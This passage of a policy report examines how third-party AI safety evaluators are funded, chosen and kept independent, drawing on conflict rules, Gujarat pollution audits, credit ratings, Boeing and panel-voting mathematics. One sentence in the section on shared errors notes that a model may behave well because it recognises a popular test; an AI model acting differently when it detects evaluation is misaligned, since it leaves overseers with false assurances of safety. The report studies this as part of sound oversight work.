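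The job talks are more worrying because the evaluator's prospects depended on Anthropic's goodwill during the assessment. No look-back period would cover them, so the checklist needs a separate question about whether anyone on the evaluation has applied for a job with the developer, discussed one or received an offer. An evaluator who answers yes should normally leave the project, since others can usually take over and the talks were her choice.

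Koivula and Tlaie also worry about assessors who take jobs at companies they have already evaluated. A form completed at publication can't cover a job that nobody has discussed yet, so the only protection is a cooling-off period, such as those Brundage and colleagues propose, in the evaluator's employment contract or in law. But a young researcher might refuse to join METR if that meant she couldn't work at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google for a year. A ban limited to developers she had personally assessed would deter fewer people, though it would still cover four of the largest developers for someone who worked on the Frontier Risk Report.

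### Anthropic's stake in an evaluator of OpenAI

AEF-1 bars only the developer under evaluation from controlling the evaluator. OpenAI could control an evaluator that assesses Anthropic, or the other way round, without breaking that rule.

Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, is a possible example. Anthropic invested in it in April 2025, in a $50 million funding round. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that Goodfire would be one of its embedded assessors. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but wouldn't prevent the assessment. Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

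It isn't clear which way such a stake would sway a report. Anthropic might gain customers if a harsh report delayed an OpenAI model, but Goodfire has a reason to be lenient, because OpenAI can decide whether to keep working with it. The two pressures might cancel out, but nobody should rely on that. The study of FDA advisers with ties to both sides was too imprecise to settle the matter. The stake could also make OpenAI's staff less candid. An engineer may hesitate to explain an unreleased model to someone whose investors include OpenAI's closest rival, even if the contract forbids Goodfire from passing anything on.

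The September letter is stricter here than AEF-1 because it says that "frontier AI companies" in general, not just the host, should not own or govern embedded evaluators. But it doesn't say whether a small minority stake counts as owning. If it does, Goodfire fails the test for as long as Anthropic keeps its shares. If only a controlling stake counts, a developer could own 40% of its rival's evaluator.

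A percentage threshold would let an evaluator check whether it complies before it signs a contract, though any exact figure is arbitrary. For instance, the rule could require disclosure of any stake and bar a competitor of the host from owning more than 5% of the evaluator or appointing one of its directors.

### Relatives, friends and colleagues

AEF-1 is not unusually lax about relatives' shares, since the federal law on judges is also strictest about the judge's own household. But that law also covers more distant relatives, including siblings, if the judge knows that the outcome could substantially affect their interests. AEF-1 could copy that distinction by requiring an evaluator to report any shares held in his own household, but a sister's shares only if he knew about them and they were worth a lot.

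Friendships are harder to write rules about. Most evaluators know people at the big developers, so if they were asked about "friends", either they would all say yes or they would disclose a lot of private information that readers don't need. It would be better to ask about the few employees who built the system under review or wrote its safety case. An evaluator who lives with one of them, used to be their partner or has recently written papers with them would be judging the work of someone close to her. Her organisation could move her to another part of the evaluation and report the move without naming anyone.

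### Donors with shares in AI companies

Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors hold stakes in AI companies without disclosing them. METR partly addresses this with a rule against accepting donations from employees of frontier AI companies, or donations made at their direction. As worded on METR's website, the rule doesn't mention investors or former employees who kept their shares.

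A viral post on X in September 2026 claimed that METR ultimately relies on the fortune of a Facebook co-founder who has invested in Anthropic. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* reported the claim without checking it. The co-founder replied that the shares are entirely in his foundation and bring him no personal benefit. According to Protos, Forbes put the stake at up to 0.8% of Anthropic, which would be worth more than $7 billion at the company's May valuation. METR doesn't list either of the two charities in the claim among the funders on its website, but it says there are "many others."

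So outsiders can't tell from METR's list whether the claim is right. METR also receives money from pooled funds, which combine many people's donations, and it may not know what all of those people own. A workable rule would cover only large donors. An evaluator could report which donors supply more than, say, 5% of its income, ask each whether they or their foundation hold a significant stake in a developer, and publish the answers. It could ask pooled funds the same question about their own largest donors.

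### Hoping to be invited back

AEF-1's checklist can't do much about an evaluator that wants to keep its access. Nearly every evaluator would say yes if asked whether it hopes to work with the developer again, so readers would learn nothing about a particular report from the answer. METR's admission that it thought about future invitations when it wrote up the Hugging Face incident was more useful because it tied the concern to specific choices in that write-up. AEF-1 could have evaluators describe how concern for the relationship influenced any decisions about scope, wording or redactions.

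To reduce the pressure on evaluators, the September letter says developers shouldn't retaliate against them for reasonable methods or unflattering conclusions. It also calls for protection from retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that would continue after a critical report.

A ban on retaliation is easiest to apply to a lawsuit, which everyone can see. A developer that doesn't renew an agreement can say it wanted different expertise or that the evaluators took up too much staff time, and both may be true. The letter's proposal that several organisations work inside each developer might help somewhat, because people would at least notice if a developer dropped the one evaluator that had criticised it and kept the others.

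### Rules with legal force

The strictest conflict rules cover people who work for governments. An American federal employee who tested a model while negotiating for a job with its developer could be committing a crime under 18 U.S.C. 208, described in the previous section. AEF-1's checklist, by contrast, has no item on job negotiations.

Under Article 68 of the European Union's AI Act, the scientific panel that advises the AI Office, the body overseeing general-purpose models, must consist of experts who are independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. This goes further than AEF-1, which covers only the developer and its direct competitors. Each expert must also publicly declare their interests, and the AI Office must have procedures to prevent and manage conflicts. The European Commission may appoint outside experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, and they must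 meet the same test of independence. Article 68 itself sets no look-back period and leaves the AI Office's procedures to determine when an expert must sit out a case.

These European rules protect the regulator's own advice, but they don't apply to METR or Faculty when a developer invites them in. For those evaluations, the EU relies mainly on a Code of Practice that developers can choose to sign. Koivula and Tlaie note that the Code specifies when a developer needs an independent assessment. But a developer can go ahead without an independent assessment if it looked early enough for a qualified independent evaluator and failed to appoint one, so a shortage of evaluators can mean that no outside assessment takes place.

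The EU is still working out what independence should mean for these evaluators. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop about the qualifications and independence they should have. A network of ten governments and government bodies, including the EU, Britain and the United States, has also issued best-practice guidance for third-party evaluators in NAAIMES (2026), but the guidance is not binding.

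The White House accord's promise of outside auditors is voluntary, and NPR describes the accord as a sign that no US government regulation is coming for now. A developer that chose an evaluator with close ties to it would therefore mainly risk its reputation.

Brundage and colleagues propose a stronger enforcer, a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of American public companies. The nonprofit could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. Such a body could make evaluators answer questions about job offers and donors even when the answers were embarrassing, whereas evaluators now choose which questions to ask themselves.

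| Rule | Ties covered | Look-back period | Consequence | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 (voluntary) | Control by the developer; current jobs; stakes in the evaluator; some household shares | None for jobs | Bar on control by the developer; disclosure of the rest | The evaluator itself |
| AI Evaluator Forum's letter (voluntary) | Ownership, governance, other significant business and pay that depends on findings | None | The evaluator should not be embedded | Nobody |
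| METR's policy (voluntary) | Anything that would materially reduce a reasonable outsider's trust | None in the test itself | Mitigation, or else disclosure | METR |
| Apollo Research's policy (voluntary) | Financial interest in the organisation under evaluation | Current interests | Recusal | Apollo |
| Brundage and colleagues (proposal) | Financial relationships, lead auditors' direct equity and job moves | Cooling-off in both directions | Disclosure, or a ban for lead auditors with equity | A new auditor of auditors |
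| EU AI Act, Article 68 (law) | Dependence on any AI provider, for experts on the scientific panel | None in the article | Ineligibility; public declaration of interests | European Commission and its AI Office |
| 18 U.S.C. 208 (law) | Federal employees' financial interests and job negotiations | Current interests | Ban unless an official grants a waiver | Federal prosecutors |

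## Who should choose and pay the reviewer?

If a panel replaces a reviewer who owns shares in the developer, the new reviewer may own none but still want to please the company, because it chose him and pays his employer. Recusal can't fix this, because the next reviewer would have the same problem. The remedy is to change who chooses and pays the reviewer, and the best evidence that this works comes from an experiment on pollution audits in India.

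### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996, the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, introduced yearly audits for plants likely to pollute heavily. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who had to visit three times a year, measure the pollutants in its waste water and smoke, and report to the state regulator. As safeguards, the rules limited an audit firm to three years in a row at the same plant, required auditors to renew their certificates every two years, and allowed the regulator to decertify anyone who filed false reports.

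Regulators, auditors and plants all agreed that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, although doing the job properly at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, randomly selected about half of them, and changed four things at those plants:

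- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- The auditor's fee came from a central pool. It was a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings in unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the repeats got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the worst quarter got 35,000.

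Near the end, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants that still hired their own auditors. About 56% of the readings there met the legal limit, but the plants' auditors had reported that about 85% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention.

Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the limit. Some firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them, so better auditors joining the scheme can't explain the drop in false reports.

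About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with assigned auditors, mainly because the dirtiest plants had cut back. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the economists' research network, puts the reduction at 28%. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme violations, so the dirtiest plants had the most to fear from an honest report.

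### Which change did the work?

The experiment doesn't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all four. Testing each change separately would have required many more plants. Accuracy pay started a year after the other three, which gives weak evidence about its effect. Reported pollution jumped at the assigned plants when it began, which fits with the bonus making auditors more honest, but something else could have changed at the same time.

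Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes probably worked only in combination. If a central pool pays but the plant still picks its auditor, lenient auditors get the most work. Repeating the measurements does little on its own, for the same reason. An auditor whom nobody can dismiss may still skip the measurements if the fee doesn't cover them. This reasoning is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it.

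Under the old safeguards, plants had to change audit firms every three years, but the reports were still false, probably because each new firm also wanted a reputation for leniency. Making AI developers change evaluators regularly may therefore achieve little if they pick each replacement themselves.

Gujarat adopted the reform across the state in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now assigns auditors to plants at random, so neither the auditors nor the regulator's officials can choose who audits whom, and the plants pay a fixed price. This suggests a company can keep paying for its own audits as long as it controls neither the choice of auditor nor the price. But J-PAL's case study gives no figures on how accurate the audits have been since 2015, so the statewide version has less evidence behind it than the original.

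One reason to expect smaller or different effects in AI is that some auditors in Gujarat were probably making up numbers, which nobody has accused METR or Apollo Research of doing. If AI evaluators' bias is mostly unconscious, a reform would have fewer blatant errors to remove.

Some kinds of AI review are also harder to check. A second team can rerun a test of what a model can do, and the developer can preserve the exact model for them, whereas the smoke from a plant in Gujarat changes from day to day. But no instrument measures whether a safety case is convincing. Paying evaluators to agree with a second evaluator would reward them for guessing the other's judgement. It would be better to pay them for finding flaws planted in old safety cases.

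Finally, plants in Gujarat faced a regulator that could penalise them. If nobody can penalise an AI developer over a bad report, more honest reports may change its behaviour less than they changed the plants'.

### Company audits after Enron

Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing it, as Koivula and Tlaie note in their proposal for funding AI assessments. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. American public companies still pay their own auditors, but a committee of independent directors, rather than the executives whose accounts are being checked, now hires the audit firm and sets its fee. The firm can't also sell the company bookkeeping, internal auditing or several other services. The partner in charge must leave the audit after five years and stay off it for another five. A cooling-off rule also bars a firm from auditing a company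 whose finance chief worked on that company's audit at the firm within the past year.

This rotation changes the partner but not the firm. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) wanted companies to be required to change firms too, according to Duflo and colleagues, but Congress didn't agree. Changing only the partner seems to help somewhat. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) studied audits in China and found that auditors demanded more corrections to the accounts in a departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first. Partners may be more careful when a successor is about to see their work, and the successor may notice things the departing partner had stopped noticing. METR could easily copy this by changing who leads its work on Anthropic every few years.

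The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects a sample of audits and charges public companies a compulsory fee. In 2019, the SEC fined the audit firm KPMG $50 million, partly because its staff had used leaked lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. KPMG got the lists with the help of people it had hired from the board. An AI scheme that relied on surprise retests would therefore need a cooling-off rule for the retesters as well as the evaluators.

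AI developers could let the independent board committees promised in the White House accord choose their evaluators, which would be better than leaving the choice to executives who want to release a model. But this arrangement suits financial audits better than AI safety assessments. Investors lose money when a company's accounts are false, and directors are supposed to represent investors. Most of the people a dangerous AI system might harm own no shares in the developer, and its directors don't represent them.

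### Credit ratings

A credit rating is an agency's opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Until about 1970, investors paid for ratings. The agencies then began charging the companies that issued the bonds, partly because investors could copy ratings without paying for them. This let an issuer show a bond to several agencies and hire the one that offered the highest rating.

The effect of the change could be measured because Moody's started charging issuers before Standard & Poor's did. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds and found that Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's while investors still paid Standard & Poor's. Once it charged issuers too, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared. The increase was concentrated among bonds that promised larger fees or carried more risk. Duflo and colleagues cite a later study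 in which Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

The best-known rating failure came in the 2008 financial crisis. Congress's commission on the crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. That figure is weaker evidence about the effect of payment than the earlier comparisons, because the agencies also badly underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide.

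AI evaluation has the same copying problem: anyone can read a published report for free, so readers are unlikely to fund evaluators. The money has to come from developers, donors or taxes. Developers could also shop around, for instance by giving several evaluators a short pilot and hiring the one with the most favorable findings. In 2008, New York's attorney general got the rating agencies to agree to charge upfront, so that they would earn something even if the issuer then hired a rival. An AI evaluator could require full payment before reporting any results.

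A developer that chooses its own reviewer can choose a different one next time. In 2010, the US Senate voted for a board that would assign rating agencies to certain securities, but the final law only required a study of the idea, and the SEC never set up the board. It may be easier to start assigning reviewers in AI evaluation now than after a large industry has grown up around developers' choices.

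### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft manufacturers' employees do much of its certification work, because they know the aircraft best and the agency would struggle to hire enough engineers. From 2009, Boeing itself appointed the employees who acted for the FAA, subject to the agency's oversight. There were about 1,500 of them, supervised by an FAA office with a few dozen staff.

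The Boeing 737 MAX had a new flight-control program that could push the plane's nose down because of one faulty sensor, and the program contributed to two crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people. A U.S. House committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the program misfired in a simulator, and had considered the result catastrophic. Some Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had perceived potential undue pressure.

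Delegation wasn't the only cause. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the program, and they could have deceived a government engineer too. But the representatives' careers depended on the company whose aircraft they were certifying. In 2020, Congress gave the FAA the power to approve the people Boeing appoints.

A future AI regulator will be tempted to delegate in the same way, because developers' risk staff know the models best. Delegation can also make oversight look stricter than it is. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared auditing in nine industries and classed aviation safety as one where public bodies are heavily involved. Yet an aviation regulator can make the final decision and still depend on the company's employees to tell it what went wrong in the simulator.

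### Resident inspectors and bank examiners

Anthropic repeated Amodei's comparison with resident bank examiners when it announced METR's access, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Another model is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which keeps its own inspectors at each nuclear power plant, usually for no more than seven years at one site. The plant's owner must give them free office space and access "equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". Plants pay for most of the NRC's budget through compulsory fees, but they can't choose or remove their inspectors.

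| | Nuclear resident inspectors | Resident bank examiners | Embedded AI evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | The NRC | A federal bank regulator | An outside organisation that the developer chose |
| Length of stay | Usually up to seven years at one plant | Usually about five years for a lead examiner | Four months for Apollo's pilot at OpenAI |
| Access | The whole plant | All the bank's books and records | Close to an employee's for METR at Anthropic, much narrower for Apollo at OpenAI |
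| What can follow from a bad finding | The NRC can fine the owner or shut the plant | The regulator can fine the bank, restrict its business or remove executives | The evaluator can publish it, subject to redactions |
| Can the company end the arrangement? | No | No | Yes |

Federal law also bars a senior bank examiner from working for a bank for a year after examining it. AI evaluators face no such restriction unless their contracts include one.

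The main thing outside reviewers lack is a legal right to work inside the companies they assess. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define it, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out. So each developer sets its own terms, and OpenAI's are much tighter than Anthropic's. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The assessors can see some of the material OpenAI's own researchers use, including source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But Apollo's six staff can examine only agreed claims about specific models, and OpenAI selects the employees they may speak to, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI may withhold material for security or commercial reasons,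 but not merely because it is unflattering.

Apollo also can't publish something it learned from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Apollo's explanation that it can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something and how this limits its conclusions. The rule keeps office rumours out of reports, but it also gives OpenAI some control over the kind of evidence that would have mattered most at Boeing, where employees knew of the danger and hadn't passed it on.

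In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, says that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements because OpenAI signed them voluntarily, but thinks they fall short of Altman's promise of employee-like access. A bank can't try to buy its regulator, but Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

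Redactions matter more in AI than in banking because AI evaluators have less power. Bank examiners' reports are mostly secret, but the regulator can still act on them. An AI evaluator's only real power is to publish, so a developer that can cut the evidence from a report can take away much of that power.

There are also few evaluators. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argued that six people can't audit a frontier developer. He also argued that the comparison with banks counts against Anthropic, because large banks get whole teams of examiners with rotating staff.

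Yet even well-staffed, independent inspectors miss things or fail to act. Wells Fargo's main regulator found in a review that its own lead examiner had known in 2010 of 700 whistleblower complaints about the bank's sales practices. The regulator didn't fine the bank until 2016. By then, staff had opened huge numbers of accounts that customers hadn't asked for. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, although NRC inspectors had been based at the plant. The agency had let the owner postpone a safety shutdown, and its inspector general concluded that it did so largely to save the owner money. Paying inspectors from public fees doesn't guarantee that they will put safety first, but neither company could have replaced its inspectors with friendlier ones.

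### Four ways to pay for AI assessment

The simplest arrangement is for the developer to pay the evaluator directly, as Anthropic does with Accenture. This needs no new law or institution, and developers can afford large teams. A contract could remove some of the pressure on the evaluator by fixing the fee in advance and guaranteeing it for several years whatever the evaluator finds, but the evaluator would still want the contract renewed.

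An evaluator funded by donations doesn't depend on the developer for income. METR already works this way, and Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic has discussed pilots with other nonprofits that would use their own funds. But the developer still decides which nonprofits get access. Koivula and Tlaie also consider philanthropy too unpredictable and small to support the whole field.

They propose a common fund instead. Each large developer would contribute perhaps 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million, and the fund would choose and pay the assessors. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society, and assessors would have to stop assessing a company after a set period. The argument by Duflo and colleagues implies that paying the assessors would do little unless the fund also chose them.

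The plan has some gaps. Five developers paying those amounts would raise $50 million to $250 million a year, and the lower figure is less than METR alone raised in commitments in six months of 2026. A developer that rents its computing power has much less capital spending than one that builds data centres, so charging for computing power, rented or owned, would be fairer. The plan relies on the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, to get the fund started, which is practical but gives the companies influence over its first rules. A company could also stop contributing to a voluntary fund after a harsh report, whereas the law requires nuclear plants and public companies to pay their fees.

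Governments could also assign evaluators or do the work themselves. Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical tests, especially those that require looking inside a model. They would have private auditors check security and company governance under public oversight, and they estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff for this. Their proposal rests on case studies of how industries arrange audits, and they didn't measure which arrangements work best.

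A government can have its own reasons to be lenient, such as wanting its country's developers to stay ahead. Companies can also look for the most lenient regulator. In 2007, the mortgage lender Countrywide switched to a US regulator that depended on fees from the lenders it supervised and had a reputation for leniency. Congress later abolished that regulator. If several agencies could clear an AI model, developers shouldn't be able to choose which one reviews theirs.

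A compulsory levy, with an independent body choosing the evaluators, would remove the most pressure on them, but it needs a law that doesn't exist. Without one, a developer such as Anthropic could still publish a list of evaluators it considers competent, let an outsider pick one at random, and keep paying a fixed fee itself, much as plants in Gujarat do.

### Specialised skills and trade secrets

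Random assignment can be limited to qualified reviewers. Gujarat required every audit team to include members with degrees in chemistry, biology and engineering, and the most polluting plants used a separate class of auditor. An AI scheme could likewise keep a list of qualified evaluators for each kind of task and draw at random only from that list, so that it wouldn't send virologists to inspect a system for monitoring AI agents.

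Drawing the reviewer at random would help even if the list were short. If four organisations can test biological risks and one of them is lenient, a developer that picks for itself can choose the lenient one every time, but a random draw selects it only 25% of the time. If the developer may reject one organisation without giving a reason, and rejects a strict one, the chance rises to 33%. When only one organisation is qualified, it would make more sense to assign that organisation and pay a second team to repeat whichever tests the second team can.

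Drawing a new evaluator for every report would also waste what evaluators learn about a developer's systems. METR had reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports before its staff moved in, and a newcomer would need months to catch up. The body that assigns evaluators could instead appoint each one for a nonrenewable term of two or three years. The evaluator would then have time to learn the systems, and it couldn't extend its term by writing a more favorable report.

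The risk to trade secrets is a more serious objection. Each new evaluator adds people who know how a developer works, and the next draw might send them to a rival. They could also learn a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Developers guard these because training a leading model costs tens of millions of dollars, as *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) points out. But evaluators rarely need to see everything. METR's staff at Anthropic work without seeing the design of the models' neural networks, and Koivula and Tlaie suggest encrypted analysis and secure test environments for sensitive material.

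Other industries let one organisation see rivals' secrets. Large accounting firms audit direct competitors with separate teams, and a US federal employee who leaks a company's trade secrets commits a crime. A law that assigned evaluators to AI developers could impose similar penalties on evaluators who leak secrets. A developer could also object to a particular evaluator, for example because a rival owns part of it, as long as someone neutral ruled on the objection. A few secrets would be dangerous if anyone else had them, such as the methods that Anthropic says are speeding up its research. For those, a small team of government employees might be safer than a changing list of outside organisations.

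## When is a panel more accurate than one reviewer?

A reviewer whom the developer neither chose nor pays can still be wrong. Adding more reviewers is a good way to catch her mistakes if the reviewers are competent and honest and make different mistakes. It can make the assessment less accurate if some of them always side with the developer, and it doesn't correct a mistake they all make. Simple probability shows how much each condition matters, and studies of scientific peer review show how noisy expert panels are in practice.

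### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the basic result in 1785. It applies to a group that chooses between two answers, one of which is right, by majority vote. Condorcet assumed that every member has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that members are right or wrong independently of each other. Under these assumptions, a group with an odd number of members becomes more accurate as it grows, and its chance of being right approaches 100%.

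If reviewers are each right 70% of the time about whether a system is safe to release, and their errors are independent, a panel of three that decides by majority vote is right 78.4% of the time. All three are right 34.3% of the time (0.7³), and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time (3 × 0.7² × 0.3). A panel of five is right 83.7% of the time and a panel of seven 87.4%, so each extra pair of reviewers adds less than the pair before. Adding just a second reviewer doesn't improve accuracy if a coin toss settles ties. Two reviewers are both right 49% of the time and split 42% of the time, and the coin toss gives the right answer in half of the splits, for a total of 70%.

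The assumption of equal skill often fails, because a panel usually recruits the best available person first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that weaker members lower the average skill but also help to outvote individual errors, and either effect can be larger. If one reviewer is right 80% of the time and two colleagues are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right only 74% of the time, so the first reviewer would do better alone. The colleagues help only if each is right more than two-thirds of the time.

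A panel can also stop fewer unsafe systems than a single reviewer would, even if each member is right most of the time. Suppose a reviewer approves 95% of safe systems but stops only 40% of unsafe ones. If nine in ten systems are safe, she is right 89.5% of the time. A majority vote of three such reviewers is right 92.9% of the time but stops only 35% of unsafe systems. Majority voting amplifies the members' tendencies, so the panel stops more unsafe systems than one member would only if each member stops more than half of them. A safety panel should therefore know how often its members catch unsafe systems, as well as how often they are right overall.

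### One captured member

A captured member votes to release every system regardless of the evidence, as Carr did in the worst case in the first section. The table shows the results when each honest member correctly judges 70% of safe systems and 70% of unsafe ones.

| Who votes | Unsafe systems stopped | Safe systems released |
|---|---|---|
| One honest reviewer | 70% | 70% |
| Three honest reviewers | 78% | 78% |
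| Five honest reviewers | 84% | 84% |
| Two honest reviewers and one captured | 49% | 91% |
| Four honest reviewers and one captured | 65% | 92% |
| Six honest reviewers and one captured | 74% | 93% |
| Two honest reviewers, both of whom must approve | 91% | 49% |

If one member is captured, a panel of three stops an unsafe system only when both honest members vote against it, which happens 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time. A panel of five needs three of its four honest members to vote against the system, which happens 65% of the time. One honest reviewer would stop it 70% of the time, so a panel with one captured member needs at least seven members to do better.

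As in Carr's case, if the captured member of a three-person panel is recused and the other two must both approve, the panel stops more unsafe systems (91%) but releases far fewer safe ones (49%).

If half of the systems are unsafe, the panel of three with a captured member is right 70% of the time overall, as are the pair that must agree and one honest reviewer. Recusing the captured member therefore makes the panel no more accurate, but it leads to fewer dangerous releases and more needless delays. That is better if releasing an unsafe system is much worse than holding back a safe one. The panel of five with a captured member is right 78% of the time overall, exactly as often as three honest reviewers. In both cases, the captured member in effect cancels an honest colleague's vote, so the panel is only as accurate overall as an honest panel with two fewer members.

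### When any member might be captured

In practice, nobody knows which reviewers are captured. Suppose each reviewer has a chance q of being captured, independently of the others. A single reviewer stops an unsafe system only if she is both honest and right, and the chance of that is s = 0.7 × (1 − q). A panel of three deciding by majority vote stops it with a chance of 3s² − 2s³.

The panel's chance of stopping an unsafe system exceeds one reviewer's by s(2s − 1)(1 − s), which is positive only when s is above one half. Since s is 0.7 × (1 − q), the panel stops fewer unsafe systems than one reviewer if q is above 2/7, or about 29%.

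At a 10% chance of capture, one reviewer stops 63% of unsafe systems and a panel of three stops 69%. At 40%, larger panels do worse. One reviewer stops 42%, three stop 38% and five stop 35%. The chance of capture above which a panel does worse than one reviewer also depends on skill. It rises to 44% if honest reviewers are right 90% of the time and falls to 17% if they are right 60% of the time.

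Nobody knows what q is for AI evaluators, and few of them are likely to approve everything regardless of the evidence. But a milder bias towards the developer has the same kind of effect if it brings a reviewer's chance of stopping an unsafe system below one half.

All three members might also be captured together, for example because the developer chose them. If there is a 40% chance that all three are captured and a 60% chance that none is, the panel stops 47% of unsafe systems. That is more than the 38% it stops when members are captured separately, because an honest member never has a captured colleague. But a larger panel of this kind can never stop more than 60% of unsafe systems, whereas a large enough panel would stop nearly all of them if members were captured separately at a rate below 2/7. The gain from adding reviewers therefore depends on who picks them, which is another reason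 to take that choice away from the developer.

### Errors that honest reviewers share

Honest reviewers can also make the same mistakes. A panel might, for example, average its n reviewers' estimates of the chance that a model will cause serious harm. The usual measure of scatter is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. If the estimates all have the same variance, and the errors of any two have correlation r, the variance of their average is (1 + (n − 1)r)/n times that of a single estimate.

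The formula comes from the variance of the sum of the estimates, which contains n individual variances and n(n − 1) terms for pairs of reviewers, each r times as large as one variance. Averaging the estimates divides this total by n². As n grows, the contribution from the individual variances shrinks towards zero, while the contribution from the pairs approaches r times one reviewer's variance.

| Correlation between errors | Panel of 3 | Panel of 5 | Panel of 12 | Unlimited panel |
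|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 20% | 8% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 47% | 36% | 27% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 60% | 54% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 87% | 84% | 82% | 80% |

The percentages show how much of one reviewer's variance remains with a panel. At a correlation of 0.5, at least half remains however large the panel is, so the panel is at best as good as two independent reviewers.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman said in an interview quoted in Conversable Economist's *Bias has been overestimated at the expense of noise* (2019) that Google has at least four people assess each job candidate independently, and that this at least halves the standard deviation of the error (the square root of the variance). The formula gives a reduction of exactly half for four assessors with uncorrelated errors. If the correlation between their errors were 0.5, the standard deviation would fall by only about a fifth.

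Majority votes have a similar limit, because the group "cannot beat the facts", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it. Suppose the evidence is clear in five cases out of six, where each reviewer is right 80% of the time, and misleading in the sixth, where each is right only 20% of the time. Each reviewer is then right 70% of the time on average. If reviewers were 70% likely to be right in every case, a panel of three would be right 78% of the time and a panel of five 84%. Here the figures are 76% and 79%, and no panel can do better than 83%, because larger panels are more likely to be wrong about the misleading cases.

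### Why AI evaluators may make the same mistakes

Secret ballots stop one reviewer's vote from influencing another's, but they don't make errors independent, because both votes may still have a common cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists shared evidence, methods, concepts and working conditions as common causes, and AI evaluation has all of these.

Reviewers on a panel can all make the same mistake because much of their evidence comes from the developer. If METR and Redwood Research hadn't noticed the gaps in OpenAI's data on the Hugging Face break-in, a third or fourth reviewer using the same data could easily have drawn the same wrong conclusion. Redactions similarly leave every panel member with the same gaps when the panel sees only the published version of a safety case.

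Evaluators also tend to use similar methods. If a model behaves well because it recognises a popular test, everyone who relies on that test will overrate the model's safety. Many evaluators have worked together, read the same research and formed similar ideas about which dangers matter, so they may overlook the same ones. They may all have to rush to meet the same release date. And if they all get help from the same AI model, they may all miss the problems it misses.

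No one seems to have published a measurement of how strongly AI evaluators' errors are correlated. This would be hard to measure from their ordinary reports, because two evaluators who agree may both be right or may both have missed the same thing. Having evaluators review old safety cases with planted flaws, as suggested earlier, would also measure this correlation.

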